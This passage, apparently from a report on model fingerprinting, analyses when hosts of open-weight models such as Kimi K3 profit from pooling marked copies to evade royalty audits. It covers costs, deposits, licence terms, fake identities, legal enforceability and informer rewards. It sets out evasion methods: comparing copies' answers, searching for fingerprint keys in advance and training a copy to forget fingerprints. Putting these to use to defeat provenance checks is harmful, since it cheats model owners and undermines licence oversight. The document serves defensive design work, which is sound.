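
kc < c + f, or f > (k − 1)c.

Pooling two copies pays only if the royalty exceeds the computing cost of one answer, and pooling ten pays only if it exceeds nine times that cost. The condition applies to each hidden query separately, so it doesn't depend on how much of their traffic the hosts hide.

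Majority voting costs less, because the coalition can stop once enough copies agree. Cheng and colleagues put the minimum number of answers at half the number of copies, rounded up. A coalition with ten copies would then compute at least five answers per query, and for pooling to pay, the royalty would have to exceed four times the cost of computing one answer.

A coalition that refuses to answer when its copies disagree also loses some customers. Under the OML protocol, it would do better to get permission for that query, pay the royalty and answer normally, and an audit would then find nothing wrong. Because the copies agree on most queries, this should add little to the coalition's costs.

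### What a royalty might be worth

Recent licensing deals for open-weight models give some idea of prices, and so of f. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The newsletter Interconnected explained that companies can use K3 internally for free, but need a separate agreement if they sell it as a service and have revenue above $20 million a year. Everybody downloads the same K3 file, though, so there are no separately marked copies to pool.

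Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3, according to an August Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*. The talks were at an early stage, but Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies. Alibaba also plans to ask major users of its next open Qwen model for a share of revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model*.

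The negotiators had not settled how to audit the number of tokens the cloud companies process. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* points out that the company paying the share would also count the tokens. Fingerprint audits address this problem.

In late July, seven companies were offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter. Willison (2026) noted that most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a query with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs the customer 1.8 cents, and a 30% royalty on it is 0.54 cents. The table shows how cheap computing has to be for a coalition to profit from avoiding that royalty.

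| Copies in the coalition | Computing cost must be below (all copies answer) | Computing cost must be below (majority vote) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 30% of the price | – |
| 3 | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 15% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 7.5% |

Pooling therefore pays only for hosts that already have wide margins. If computing costs less than 30% of the price, an honest host keeps more than 40% after paying for computing and the royalty. A coalition of ten in which every copy answers would need an honest margin above 66%. Competition normally pushes such margins down, though it may not have done so yet for K3. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* reported that hosts were charging unusually similar prices even though they buy their own processors and their costs differ.

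Hosts rarely publish their computing costs, but the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek did so in March 2025, in its *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview*. It estimated its costs at about $87,000 a day, and said it would have earned about $562,000 a day if it had charged the full price of its R1 model for every token, which puts computing at 15.5% of the price. DeepSeek's real revenue was much lower because it gave discounts and free access, and the share could be quite different for K3. But if 15.5% is roughly right, two hosts would save money by pooling and three would lose a little. A platform that could trace coalitions of three, with about 500 fingerprints in each copy, would then be protected against every coalition that would save money by pooling.

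This estimate assumes every extra answer costs the average amount. K3's file is 1.56 terabytes, so ten copies take up 15.6 terabytes of memory, which would be expensive for one company to provide. Ten hosts that each run their own copy already have that memory. When their machines would otherwise be idle, extra answers cost them little more than the electricity.

### Cheaper ways to compare copies

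The condition also assumes that every copy writes a full answer, which isn't necessary. A language model writes one token at a time, but it can check a finished text in a single pass, much as it reads a prompt. One copy could write the answer while the others check whether they would have chosen the same tokens.

In the example above, each checking copy reads 2,000 tokens. At K3's input price that costs 0.6 cents, a third of the price of a full answer. In their main experiments, Nasery and colleagues used responses one token long, so the coalition could compare just the first token. Each extra copy would then read the 1,000-token prompt and predict one token, for about 0.3 cents, or a sixth of the full price. If r is the cost of a check as a share of the cost of a full answer, the condition becomes

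f > (k − 1)rc.

With a 30% royalty and DeepSeek's estimate of computing costs, the largest profitable coalition grows from two copies to six if the other copies check the whole answer, and to 12 if they check only the first token. These figures are rough because prices may not reflect the true costs of reading and writing, and the savings shrink when prompts are much longer than answers. Still, they weaken the argument that running costs alone will keep coalitions well below ten.

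The platform can make comparison more work by planting responses that look ordinary at first and differ only later. The longer responses that Nasery and colleagues tried don't have this effect, because the unusual token comes first and the rest follows from it. The platform should also vary the length of its keys. Both teams used 16-token keys, and a coalition that knew this could skip the comparison for every longer prompt.

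### Pooling once

Running costs don't protect the platform if the hosts can do all the work in advance. For example, if they averaged the weights of their copies, even the smallest royalty would be worth avoiding. But the merged model would probably still carry their fingerprints, as one did when Cheng and colleagues merged four copies.

Searching for the keys in advance may be a more serious threat. Nasery and colleagues generate a key by choosing one of the 10,000 most common English words and asking a public model for a sentence that starts with it. They use a low temperature, which makes the model favour its most likely words. A coalition could use the same method, send the resulting sentences to all its copies and note where their answers differ. If it generated 1,000 sentences for each word, it would have ten million prompts of 16 tokens each, and processing them would cost about $480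 per copy at K3's input price.

Nobody appears to have tested how many keys such a search would find, but a commonplace sentence such as "Proteins are the building blocks of life" seems fairly easy to generate again. If the search found the keys, the coalition could train one copy to forget the fingerprints that the others lack, and run only that copy. Fingerprints that all members carry would remain, so a good code could still identify a member, but the coalition would no longer pay for extra answers. A platform that relies on running costs therefore has to keep secret how it generates keys or make the keys much more varied.

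### When evasion is worth more than the royalty

A host may also want to avoid identification so that it can serve customers whom the licence excludes or sell the model for a forbidden purpose. If doing so adds v to its profit per query, pooling pays when f + v > (k − 1)c.

Suppose a coalition of ten answers ten million queries at the K3 prices above, and every copy writes a full answer. By DeepSeek's cost estimate, the nine extra copies cost about $250,000. The coalition avoids only $54,000 in royalties, so nobody would do this just to save on fees. But a company making $1 million in profit from a forbidden contract could afford the extra computing. Running costs therefore discourage underpayment much better than they prevent misuse.

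Comparing answers is less useful to a coalition that wants to publish the model, because it hides the copies only while they run behind a service. If the coalition posts its files online, the platform can download them and test each copy separately.

### How large a deposit has to be

Where pooling would otherwise pay, the platform can make it unprofitable by taking a deposit from each host. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). A rational offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty and the chance of having to pay it. If the chance of detection is q and the penalty is D, a host that cares only about average returns stays honest when

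q × D > gain.

Suppose ten hosts would each gain $100,000 by pooling, after paying for the extra computing, and the platform has a 99% chance of tracing the coalition. If it identifies all ten, each deposit must be slightly more than $101,000. If it can be sure of identifying only one, that one deposit must outweigh the group's entire $1 million gain, so every host must deposit about $1.01 million. The result is the same for a single host that doesn't know who will be caught, because it has a 9.9% chance of losing its deposit, and 9.9% of $1.01 million is about $100,000.

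The group-clearing procedure of Cheng and colleagues identifies every member of a coalition, but its guarantee doesn't cover coalitions that choose freely which answer to give. For those coalitions, Tardos's code, the random assignment of Nasery and colleagues, and the other scheme of Cheng and colleagues are guaranteed to identify only one member. The hosts decide how their coalition behaves, so the platform has to plan for the $1.01 million deposit.

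In practice a Tardos code may identify several members. If it identified five of the ten, deposits of about $202,000 would be enough. But a coalition can prevent this by using the same member's answer whenever the copies disagree. That member gets nearly all the blame, and the others can agree in advance to compensate it.

A coalition's total gain grows with its size only up to a point, because each extra copy also adds to the cost of every query. The next table combines the two effects for hosts of equal size, using a 30% royalty, DeepSeek's cost estimate, a 99% chance of detection and one identified member. It gives the deposit as a share of the revenue a host earns from the model between two tests.

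| What the other copies do | Largest coalition that pays | Coalition with the largest total gain | Deposit needed per host |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a full answer | 2 | 2 | 29% |
| Check the finished answer | 6 | 3 | 60% |
| Check the first token | 12 | 6 | 104% |

In the second row, for example, each of three hosts saves the 30% royalty and spends 10.3% of its revenue on checks by the two other copies. Each host gains 19.7% of its revenue, and together the three gain 59% of one host's revenue. If a host earns $20 million a year from the model and the platform tests every three months, the deposits for the three rows are about $1.5 million, $3 million and $5.2 million.

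### Better detection or a larger penalty

Becker noted that fines cost society little, while catching more offenders takes police and courts, so catching few offenders and fining them heavily can seem efficient. A platform that likewise accepted a 50% chance of detection would save only a fifth of its marks, by Laarhoven and de Weger's formulas, and would have to roughly double every deposit, from $1.01 million to $2 million in the ten-host example.

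In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin also found more consistent evidence that the likelihood of getting caught deters crime than that severe punishment does. Much of the research he reviewed concerns individuals and prison sentences, and companies may weigh financial risks more carefully. A company can't avoid losing a deposit by going bankrupt, as it might with an ordinary fine, because the platform already holds the money.

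If hosts learn to remove most of the fingerprints and the real chance of detection falls to 10%, the deposit in the example has to be more than $10 million. No deposit is large enough if the chance falls to zero.

### Protecting innocent hosts

Large deposits make false accusations much more harmful because the whole loss falls on one company and could ruin it, even when the average loss is small. If each test has a 1% chance of costing one innocent host its $1.01 million deposit, the average loss across 1,000 hosts is only about $10 per host per test.

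For codes whose length is proportional to ln(N/δ), much greater protection requires only moderately more fingerprints. With 1,000 copies, reducing the error rate δ from 1% to one in a million raises ln(N/δ) from 11.5 to 20.7, so the platform needs 80% more fingerprints. The same reduction triples the number of fingerprints needed for the group-clearing procedure of Cheng and colleagues, because their formula multiplies the whole total by log(1/δ).

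Even an 80% increase in code length leads to larger deposits. By the large-K estimate, a Tardos code for ten copies grows from about 5,700 marks to 10,200, and a model that can hold 24,576 fingerprints then allows four full tests instead of eight. Over a two-year licence, the time between tests doubles from three months to six, and so does the amount a coalition can gain before the next one. Deposits have to double as well, so the longer code protects innocent hosts from losing their deposits but increases the amount they could lose.

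The platform can avoid most of this by using the shorter code for routine tests and running a second test, with new fingerprints, if one of them points to a host. It then adds the scores from both tests and takes the deposit only if the total passes a stricter threshold. Together the two tests use 11,400 marks, more than the 10,200 needed for an error rate of one in a million, but the platform uses the extra fingerprints only after an accusation. A false alarm in the first test does not by itself cost the host its deposit.

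More fingerprints don't help a host if someone steals its copy. The test would correctly identify the copy, but the host would lose its deposit despite being the victim. The platform therefore needs evidence of who was running the service, as well as which copy it used, before it confiscates a deposit.

### What deposits cost small hosts

A deposit is expensive even for a host that never loses it. If a company could otherwise earn 10% a year on its money, a deposit of $1.01 million costs it $101,000 a year, about as much as each host in the example would gain by cheating. The platform could pay interest, but then it would bear part of the cost. A large cloud company could easily absorb the expense, but a start-up with $500,000 in annual revenue could not afford the deposit.

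Scaling deposits to each host's revenue seems fairer, but it lets a coalition shift the risk to a member with a small deposit. Nine large hosts could recruit a small one with a $20,000 deposit and use its copy's answer whenever the copies disagree. The platform would probably identify the small host and take its $20,000, while the others kept nearly all of their gain. Requiring the same high deposit from every host prevents this, but it may conflict with legal limits on penalties, because a small host could lose far more than it could gain.

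An exemption for small companies, like the one in K3's licence, would cause the same problem if a platform applied it to individually marked copies. Hosts below the threshold would have copies but no deposit to lose, which would make them ideal coalition partners.

Small companies could still sell access to the model without holding a copy. Wallstreetcn distinguishes companies that run K3 on their own processors from resellers, which pass their customers' queries to another provider. Resellers have no weights to pool, so the platform would not need a deposit from them. But they would lose the main advantages of an open-weight model, because they could not fine-tune the weights themselves or keep their customers' data on their own machines.

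## Which licence terms and entry rules can keep coalitions small?

The plan to resist ten pooled copies depends on the platform discouraging larger pools. Cheng and colleagues devote only one sentence to how, writing that the platform can add barriers "such as incentives and license terms" to keep K, the number of pooled copies, "small, say ten". They don't name any licence term aimed at coalitions or explain why the limit should be ten rather than five or 20.

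The licence Cheng and colleagues describe elsewhere is mainly about reporting queries and paying for them. If a host passes its copy to somebody who misuses it, the host is penalised. The platform links each copy to the host's identity, but they don't explain how it would check that identity, how many copies one host may hold, or whether hosts may run their copies together. They describe a coalition attacker as a host that has "legitimately acquired" several copies, so one company could apparently collect ten without breaking any rule.

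### What current licences contain

The licence that Moonshot AI attached to Kimi K3 in July 2026 would permit almost everything a coalition does. It lets people copy, modify, merge, distribute, sublicense and sell the model free of charge. The main exception is that large hosting businesses need a separate agreement. The $20 million threshold for that requirement applies to the combined revenue of a company and its affiliates.

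Counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding the threshold by moving its hosting business into a small subsidiary. However, the licence doesn't define "affiliate" and has no clauses on audits, record-keeping or termination. Moonshot could put such clauses in its separate agreements. These would cover most of the market, since almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed the threshold, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*.

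Other developers set different limits. Mistral's Devstral 2 licence grants no rights to companies whose worldwide monthly revenue exceeds a cap, as Willison noted. MiniMax requires written permission for any commercial use of its M2.7 model, and the model service Ollama began hosting it only after getting a commercial licence, BestHub reported.

| Licence | Who needs further permission | Does the threshold cover the corporate group? |
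| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Nobody, but very large products must display the model's name | – |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue | Yes |
| Llama 4 (2025) | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model | Yes |
| Devstral 2 (2025) | Companies above a monthly revenue cap | Yes |
| MiniMax M2.7 (2026) | All commercial users | – |

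None of these licences limits how many copies a company may hold, because everybody downloads the same file. A platform that marks each copy would have to set that limit itself, though it could borrow the idea of counting a corporate group as one licensee.

### How Cursor's use of Kimi came to light

The dispute over Cursor's Composer 2 shows how an owner might learn of a possible breach today. A developer called Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program on his machine and read the name of the model it was requesting, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. The name included "kimi-k2p5-rl", which indicates Kimi K2.5 further trained by reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it soon did so again. If it had blocked it from the start, or had renamed the model, Fynn would have found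 no sign of Kimi.

Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, then reported that Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, was identical to Kimi's. He publicly asked why Cursor wasn't respecting the licence or paying fees, according to VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*. Du apparently didn't know about Cursor's arrangement with Fireworks at the time.

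A fingerprint audit would not have needed a careless label. But if Moonshot had given each host a marked copy, a match would probably have pointed to Fireworks, whose copy Cursor was using with permission. The platform would still have needed a record of the companies Fireworks served. The fingerprints also might not have survived Cursor's own training, which went far beyond the short fine-tuning runs in the survival experiments.

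VentureBeat also questioned whether Cursor had met the duty to display Kimi's name. The K3 licence addresses this situation by waiving both that duty and the separate agreement for anyone who uses K3 through a "certified inference partner". This makes it even more important that the partner keeps accurate customer records.

### Terms that would make pooling harder

The next table lists six terms that a platform could write into its licences.

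| Term | What it would prevent | How the platform might notice a breach | Where it exists now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One copy per corporate group | A company comparing copies of its own | Ownership records, shared staff or payments | A proposal, though current licences count revenue by group |
| No pooling, merging or transfer of marked copies | Joint services and borrowed copies | A fingerprint test or an inspection | A proposal; OML 1.0 penalises a host if a third party misuses its copy |
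| Consent to unannounced audits | Hosts banning auditors or suing them | Blocked accounts or a refused inspection | Business software contracts often have audit clauses |
| Use records | Unreported queries | Auditors' queries missing from the record | OML 1.0 |
| Joint liability | Members leaving one host to take the blame | It applies after another breach comes to light | A proposal |
| Termination | Continued use after a breach | The service answers keys after permissions stop | Llama 4 |

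Limiting each group to one copy is probably the most useful of these rules because the platform can apply it before releasing any weights. It also places little burden on honest hosts, who seldom need a second copy with different marks. A company with 50 data centres, for example, can run the same marked file in all of them.

A ban on pooling is harder to police, because the platform learns of a coalition mainly through the fingerprint test that the coalition is trying to defeat. An inspector who could examine machines and their network traffic would have a fair chance of finding a coalition directly, since a service that compares ten copies of K3 has to store about 15.6 terabytes of weights, and ten hosts that each run their own copy have to exchange users' queries and answers over a network. The licence has to give the platform the right to inspect, because few companies would let an inspector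 in voluntarily.

The ban should also be narrow. It only needs to cover merging or comparing two marked copies of the same model, and a general ban on merging would stop a hospital from merging its copy with a separate medical model.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that hosts could file their permission requests in batches so that users don't have to wait. A coalition could then compare its copies' answers before filing and report only the queries on which the copies disagreed. Most of the reported queries would look ordinary, and the coalition would have permission for nearly every key that could expose it.

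But an auditor can check for this by mixing ordinary questions with the keys. Suppose the auditor sends 20 keys that only some copies carry and 20 similar questions that aren't keys. If the host has permission for all 20 keys but only two of the other questions, it is almost certainly telling the two kinds apart, since the chance of this split by luck is about one in 600 million. A host that sends some of its traffic to another model should report both kinds at roughly the same rate, provided the keys look natural. The test would give the platform good grounds for an inspection, though it doesn't show who the other members are.

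Joint liability makes each member of a coalition responsible for the full amount the coalition failed to pay. This removes much of the benefit of letting one poorly funded host take the blame, but only if the platform can identify the other members. It could also make a host liable after someone steals its copy, so a fair version would excuse hosts that took reasonable care of their copies and promptly reported the theft.

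Termination leaves the weights on the host's machines, but it makes later tests simpler. The platform stops issuing permissions, so any planted response is evidence of unlicensed use.

### One company with ten accounts

All these terms assume that the platform knows which hosts are independent of each other. A single actor that registers ten companies and obtains ten copies is a coalition of ten, without having to persuade a partner, divide the gains or worry that another member will confess.

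A host with nine fake partners has less to gain than ten real hosts of the same size, because it can avoid royalties only on its own traffic. If ten equal hosts would gain $1 million by pooling, one of them with nine fake partners would gain $100,000. With a 99% chance of detection, a deposit of about $101,000 per account would deter it, even if the platform identified only one of the accounts. A company with ten times as much traffic could gain the full $1 million alone, so the platform should check its largest applicants most carefully.

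John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, described the general problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He studied networks of computers that rely on one another without a central organiser. Such a network may store a file on several computers in case one fails or misbehaves, but this doesn't help if one person controls them all. Douceur showed that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, people can always create fake ones except under unrealistic assumptions.

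He also considered asking each participant to prove that it has its own computing power, storage or network capacity. Somebody with ten times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can still pass as ten participants. Unless all participants take the test at the same time, somebody can reuse the same resources to create an unlimited number of fake identities.

A test of computing power would be especially weak against a coalition that compares answers, because it already has enough machines to run ten copies. A deposit is somewhat better, since the same money can't back ten accounts at once. But if a start-up can afford the deposit, a large cloud company can pay it many times over. Oh and colleagues propose requiring a stake to discourage fake identities among people who submit training data, and the same limit applies there.

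The platform can act as the trusted authority because nobody gets a marked copy without going through it. This partly conflicts with the "permissionless access" that Oh and colleagues want, which would let anyone join without approval.

#### Identity and ownership checks

AI companies already check some customers' identities. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a check that asked organisations for a government-issued ID from a supported country before they could use certain models. One ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. At that rate, a person acting alone would need 810 days to verify ten organisations, but ten employees could do it at once. A company could still set up fake hosts under such a rule, but doing so quickly would involve more people, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

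A platform could require companies to disclose who owns and controls them, and refuse a second copy to companies with a common owner. US banks have had to collect this information since 2018, identifying everyone who owns at least 25% of a company that opens an account and one person who controls it. Under the same rule, however, five people who each hold 20% would fall below the threshold, and the person in control could be a hired director. The platform could lower the threshold to 10% and also look for shared addresses, bank accounts, engineers and servers. Determined cheats could still use nominees, who hold shares on someone else's behalf, but would have to trust them for the whole life of the licence.

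#### Fees and limits on copies

A fee for each copy makes fake accounts more expensive even if the platform never recognises them. Suppose a host earns $20 million a year from the model and has nine fake accounts. At the prices and costs used for K3 earlier, it avoids $6 million in royalties and spends about $4.65 million to have the nine extra copies check the first token of each answer. That leaves a gain of $1.35 million before any penalty, which a fee of $150,000 a year for each copy would cancel.

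The same fee would heavily burden a start-up with $500,000 in revenue, which already owes $150,000 in royalties. The platform could count the fee towards the royalties, so that an honest start-up of that size paid nothing extra. But the cheating host could report $500,000 through each of its ten accounts and hide the other $15 million. Its ten fees would cover the royalties on the reported revenue, and it would still gain about $1 million by cheating. A fee that places little burden on small hosts therefore wouldn't do much to stop a large host from cheating.

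The platform can also limit how many copies a group may hold at once. It can enforce this limit when it issues copies, but it can't confirm that a host has deleted an old file after a renewal. To make the old and new copies less useful for comparison, the platform can plant the old copy's unused fingerprints in the new one at renewal, so that the two differ on fewer keys.

The platform could also give identical marks to companies it believes are related, so that they couldn't learn which prompts are keys by comparing their copies. It could then no longer tell these companies apart by their fingerprints, which doesn't matter much if they have the same owner. If they are unrelated, an innocent host could have the same marks as a cheat, so the platform would need other evidence before it took either company's deposit.

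### Whether a court would uphold the penalties

Contract law limits how much a company can charge for a breach. In the United States, section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law, allows parties to fix damages in advance if the amount is reasonable. Reasonableness depends on the expected or actual loss and how hard that loss is to prove. An unreasonably large sum is a penalty and can't be enforced. A platform that sets deposits according to what a coalition could gain may therefore be unable to enforce them, because a court will judge the amount against the owner's loss.

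Joint liability might make a court less likely to treat the deposit as a penalty. In the earlier example, ten hosts each gain $100,000 and must each deposit $1.01 million. If they check only the first token, at the same K3 prices, each avoids about $444,000 in royalties. The deposit is more than twice what each host owes for itself, and a court could well consider that a penalty. But together the hosts avoid about $4.4 million. If every member has agreed to be liable for the whole sum, each deposit is less than a quarter of the debt. The platform could also argue that an agreed sum is more reasonable because unreported queries are hard to count.

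English law leaves more room for deterrence. In *Cavendish Square Holding v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a clause is a penalty if it imposes a burden "out of all proportion" to the other party's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. In the joined case, *ParkingEye v Beavis*, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the parking company had suffered no direct loss. A platform could similarly argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing collusion that it will often fail to detect, but a court might still reject a deposit far larger than any likely loss.

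### Third parties and hosts abroad

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. If a host leaks its copy, the owner can claim against the host under the contract. A stranger who runs the leaked weights hasn't agreed to the contract, so the owner would have to rely on another right against them, such as copyright.

Copyright may not protect model weights. US law requires a human author, as an appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture whose only listed author was an AI system. People choose a model's design and training data, but an automated process calculates the weights. No court appears to have settled whether those human choices are enough for copyright. This matters a good deal for a licence like K3's, which sets conditions on files that anyone can download.

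Individually licensed copies may have better trade secret protection than openly published ones. The owner can require every host to keep its weights confidential, and trade secret law can also reach an outsider who knew, or should have known, that somebody had obtained the weights improperly. An owner that publishes its weights gives up that protection, and a platform with thousands of hosts might also struggle to persuade a court that the weights were still secret.

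Suing a host in another country is slow, and local courts may not enforce a foreign judgment. A licence can instead send disputes to arbitration. More than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to recognise most foreign arbitration awards. A deposit strengthens the platform's position because the platform already holds the money. Cheng and colleagues suggest keeping deposits in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that move money according to fixed rules. The host, not the platform, would then have to start legal proceedings. But automatic confiscation could take a host's money before anybody has heard its defence. Freezing the deposit first and allowing time for an appeal would be safer.

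### A fingerprint match as evidence

A match is statistical evidence, and an error rate that sounds low can mislead a court. Suppose one in 100 suspected services runs a coalition, and a test detects 99% of coalitions but also flags 1% of innocent hosts. In 10,000 tests, the platform would make 99 correct accusations and 99 false ones. If it cut the false-alarm rate to one in a million, it would expect about one false accusation in 100 rounds of 10,000 tests. This is another reason to run a second test before taking a deposit.

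The platform also chooses the fingerprints, runs the test and may keep the deposit, so a host has reason to distrust the result. The platform could address this by giving an independent party a sealed copy of the fingerprint table before distributing the model. An arbitrator could later confirm that nobody had changed the table.

The accused host will want to see the table, but showing it would expose unused keys and help a coalition avoid the next test. The platform could disclose only the keys it had already used and let an independent expert repeat the calculation. Separate proof of who was running the copy could come from contracts, payment records or server logs.

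### What these terms cost in openness

The European Union's AI Act places fewer duties on developers who release models under genuinely open licences. They don't have to prepare certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and developers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemptions don't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations does.

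In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines explaining which licences count as open. The licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence generally doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, restricts companies above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Developers can still ask for attribution. They can also verify users' identities for safety or security, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly.

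Under these rules, Llama 4, Kimi K3, Devstral 2 and MiniMax M2.7 would fail. Kimi K2.5 would probably pass, since its added clause concerns only attribution. Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight" rather than open source, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

A platform that issues marked copies for a royalty would also fail to qualify for the exemptions, because it charges for use and forbids hosts to pass their copies on. Identity checks alone would not necessarily disqualify it. The extra paperwork required without the exemptions is probably a minor expense for a company that already collects royalties and manages hundreds of contracts, and developers of systemic-risk models are not eligible for the exemptions anyway.

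The ban on sharing copies would burden users more. A university that improved its copy couldn't publish the result for others to download, although such sharing is a large part of what makes open-weight models useful. The platform could let the university publish a low-rank adapter instead, which other licensed hosts could add to their own nearly identical copies.

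## Can rewards for informers break up a coalition?

A fingerprint test may identify only one member of a coalition, but the members usually know each other. The platform could therefore reward the first host that reports its coalition and let that host keep its deposit. Each additional member would then be another company that could report the others. Competition authorities make a similar offer, called leniency, to members of cartels, which are groups of companies that secretly agree not to compete.

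### When reporting beats staying

Suppose a coalition has k members, each of which gains g between two fingerprint tests and has lodged a deposit D. The next test has a chance q of identifying one member, and the risk is the same for all of them. A member can report now, pay the royalties it owes, keep its deposit and collect a reward R. If it stays, each of the others may report before the test, with probability h. The chance that none of them does is

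s = (1 − h)ᵏ⁻¹.

If one of them does, the member that stayed loses both its gain and its deposit. Reporting therefore pays when

R > s(g − qD/k) − (1 − s)D.

The table gives the smallest reward that makes reporting worthwhile when the deposit is only $200,000. The gain of $100,000 per host and the 99% chance of detection are the same as in the earlier deposit example.

| Chance that each other member reports | Coalition of three | Coalition of ten |
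| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $34,000 | $80,200 |
| 2% | $24,700 | $33,600 |
| 5% | $11,200 | No reward needed |

If the members trust each other completely, the larger coalition is harder to break because ten hosts share the risk of the test. But small doubts about each partner add up faster in a large group. If each partner has a 5% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is 37% with nine partners and about 10% with two. The larger coalition also forfeits more money that the platform can use to pay the reward, with $1.8 million from nine deposits compared with $400,000 from two.

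### Evidence from cartels

The formula doesn't predict how likely people are to report each other. In *An Experimental Study of Leniency Programs*, Hamaguchi and Kawagoe (2005) put 112 students into groups of two or seven. Every group had to collude, and each member then chose whether to report the collusion. Reporting cut a member's fine from 40 points to five, but staying silent earned more over a whole game, about 157 points compared with 115, as long as the others stayed silent too.

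Their fitted model implies that at least one person reported in about 20% of first games among pairs and 88% among groups of seven. If people in the larger groups had been no more ready to report than people in pairs, the figure for groups of seven would have been about 54%. The larger groups had more potential informers, and their members also seem to have trusted each other less. A follow-up, *Group size effects on cartel formation and the enforcement power of leniency programs*, found the same effect of size, and also found that rewards did a great deal to break up cartels.

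Real cartels are harder to study because nobody can count the ones that stay hidden. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used the complete US record of cartel charges over 20 years, which covers 207 cartels according to Borrell, García and colleagues (2022) in *Cartel destabilization effect of leniency programs*. Discoveries peaked after the United States expanded its leniency programme in 1993, and then fell back. This pattern is consistent with leniency first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones, but discoveries could also have fallen because cartels learned to hide better.

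Brenner studied 61 European cases and found no increase in the number or duration of detected cartels. *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2024) had a better basis for comparison, because the European Union introduced leniency in 1996 and Spain only in 2008. Across its 243 cases, the average lifetime of detected cartels nearly doubled at first and later fell by around 57%. The initial rise fits a theory in which the weakest cartels collapse at once, so the authorities discover the longer-lived ones. But Borrell and colleagues could not tell whether leniency makes undetected cartels more stable.

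Rewards for informers might deter some coalitions but help others stay together. In several experiments, leniency for cartel members who reported their cartel reduced the number of cartels, but those that still formed charged higher prices. One possible reason is that members can use the threat of reporting to punish a partner that breaks their agreement. A coalition of hosts could use the platform's reward in the same way.

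Informers also seem to need pressure to come forward. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015), in *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders*, estimated that 80% to 90% of US leniency applications came after an investigation had begun. Rewards for hosts would therefore probably work best alongside fingerprint tests. When a first test points to one host, the platform could give every other host a few weeks to come forward before it runs the second.

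The immunity has to be complete. An informer in a cartel may escape the public fine and still face claims from customers. In an experiment reported in *The Effects of Private Damage Claims on Cartel Activity* (Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues, 2021), such claims led to fewer cartels but made the remaining ones more stable. A platform that makes coalition members jointly liable for unpaid royalties should therefore charge an informer only for its own share.

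### What holds a coalition together

The formula above spreads the risk of detection equally, but a real coalition has to negotiate who bears it. Lin, Zhao and Liu (2007) studied this problem among people who pool marked copies of films and other media. Each member wants the most profit and the least risk, so they have to agree on how to divide both. They analysed the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the agreement that maximises the product of the members' gains. A member's gain is the difference between what it gets under the agreement and what it would get without one.

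Suppose the ten hosts always use the same member's answer when their copies disagree. That member expects to lose $198,000 and gain $100,000, so it will refuse unless the others compensate it. If the hosts can pay each other and would gain nothing without a deal, the Nash bargaining solution divides the total expected net gain equally. The other nine each pay that member $19,800, and all ten expect to gain $80,200.

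The difficulty is when to pay the exposed host. If the nine pay in advance, the host can take their $178,200 and then report them for the reward. If they promise to pay after the test, they can break the promise, and the host can hardly sue them. Paying in small instalments would reduce the problem, since neither side would owe the other much at any time.

Lin, Zhao and Liu (2011) point out that the form of collusion that profits one member most may not suit the rest. They also modelled time pressure: a pirated film sells best early, so the colluders have to agree quickly. Hosts are under less pressure because they can earn money from a model for months, although they pay avoidable royalties for every day they haggle. *Behavior Modeling and Forensics for Multimedia Social Networks*, a thesis on the same subject, concludes that the need for agreement rules out some kinds of collusion. A platform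 might therefore face fewer collusion strategies in practice than a fingerprinting code has to withstand.

### Contracts that make betrayal pay

Colluders can also bind each other with money. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, worked out how to break such a bond in cloud computing. A client gives the same calculation to two cloud companies and compares their results. The clouds could save the cost of computing by both sending the same wrong answer. Dong and colleagues describe three contracts:

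1. In the Prisoner's contract, each cloud lodges a deposit with the client's job. If the answers differ, a trusted third party redoes the calculation. A cloud that cheated loses its deposit, and an honest partner receives that money minus the third party's fee.
2. The Colluder's contract is the clouds' secret response. The cloud that proposes the fraud, the ringleader, pays the other a bribe. Each also lodges a second deposit, which goes to its partner if it fails to send the agreed wrong answer.
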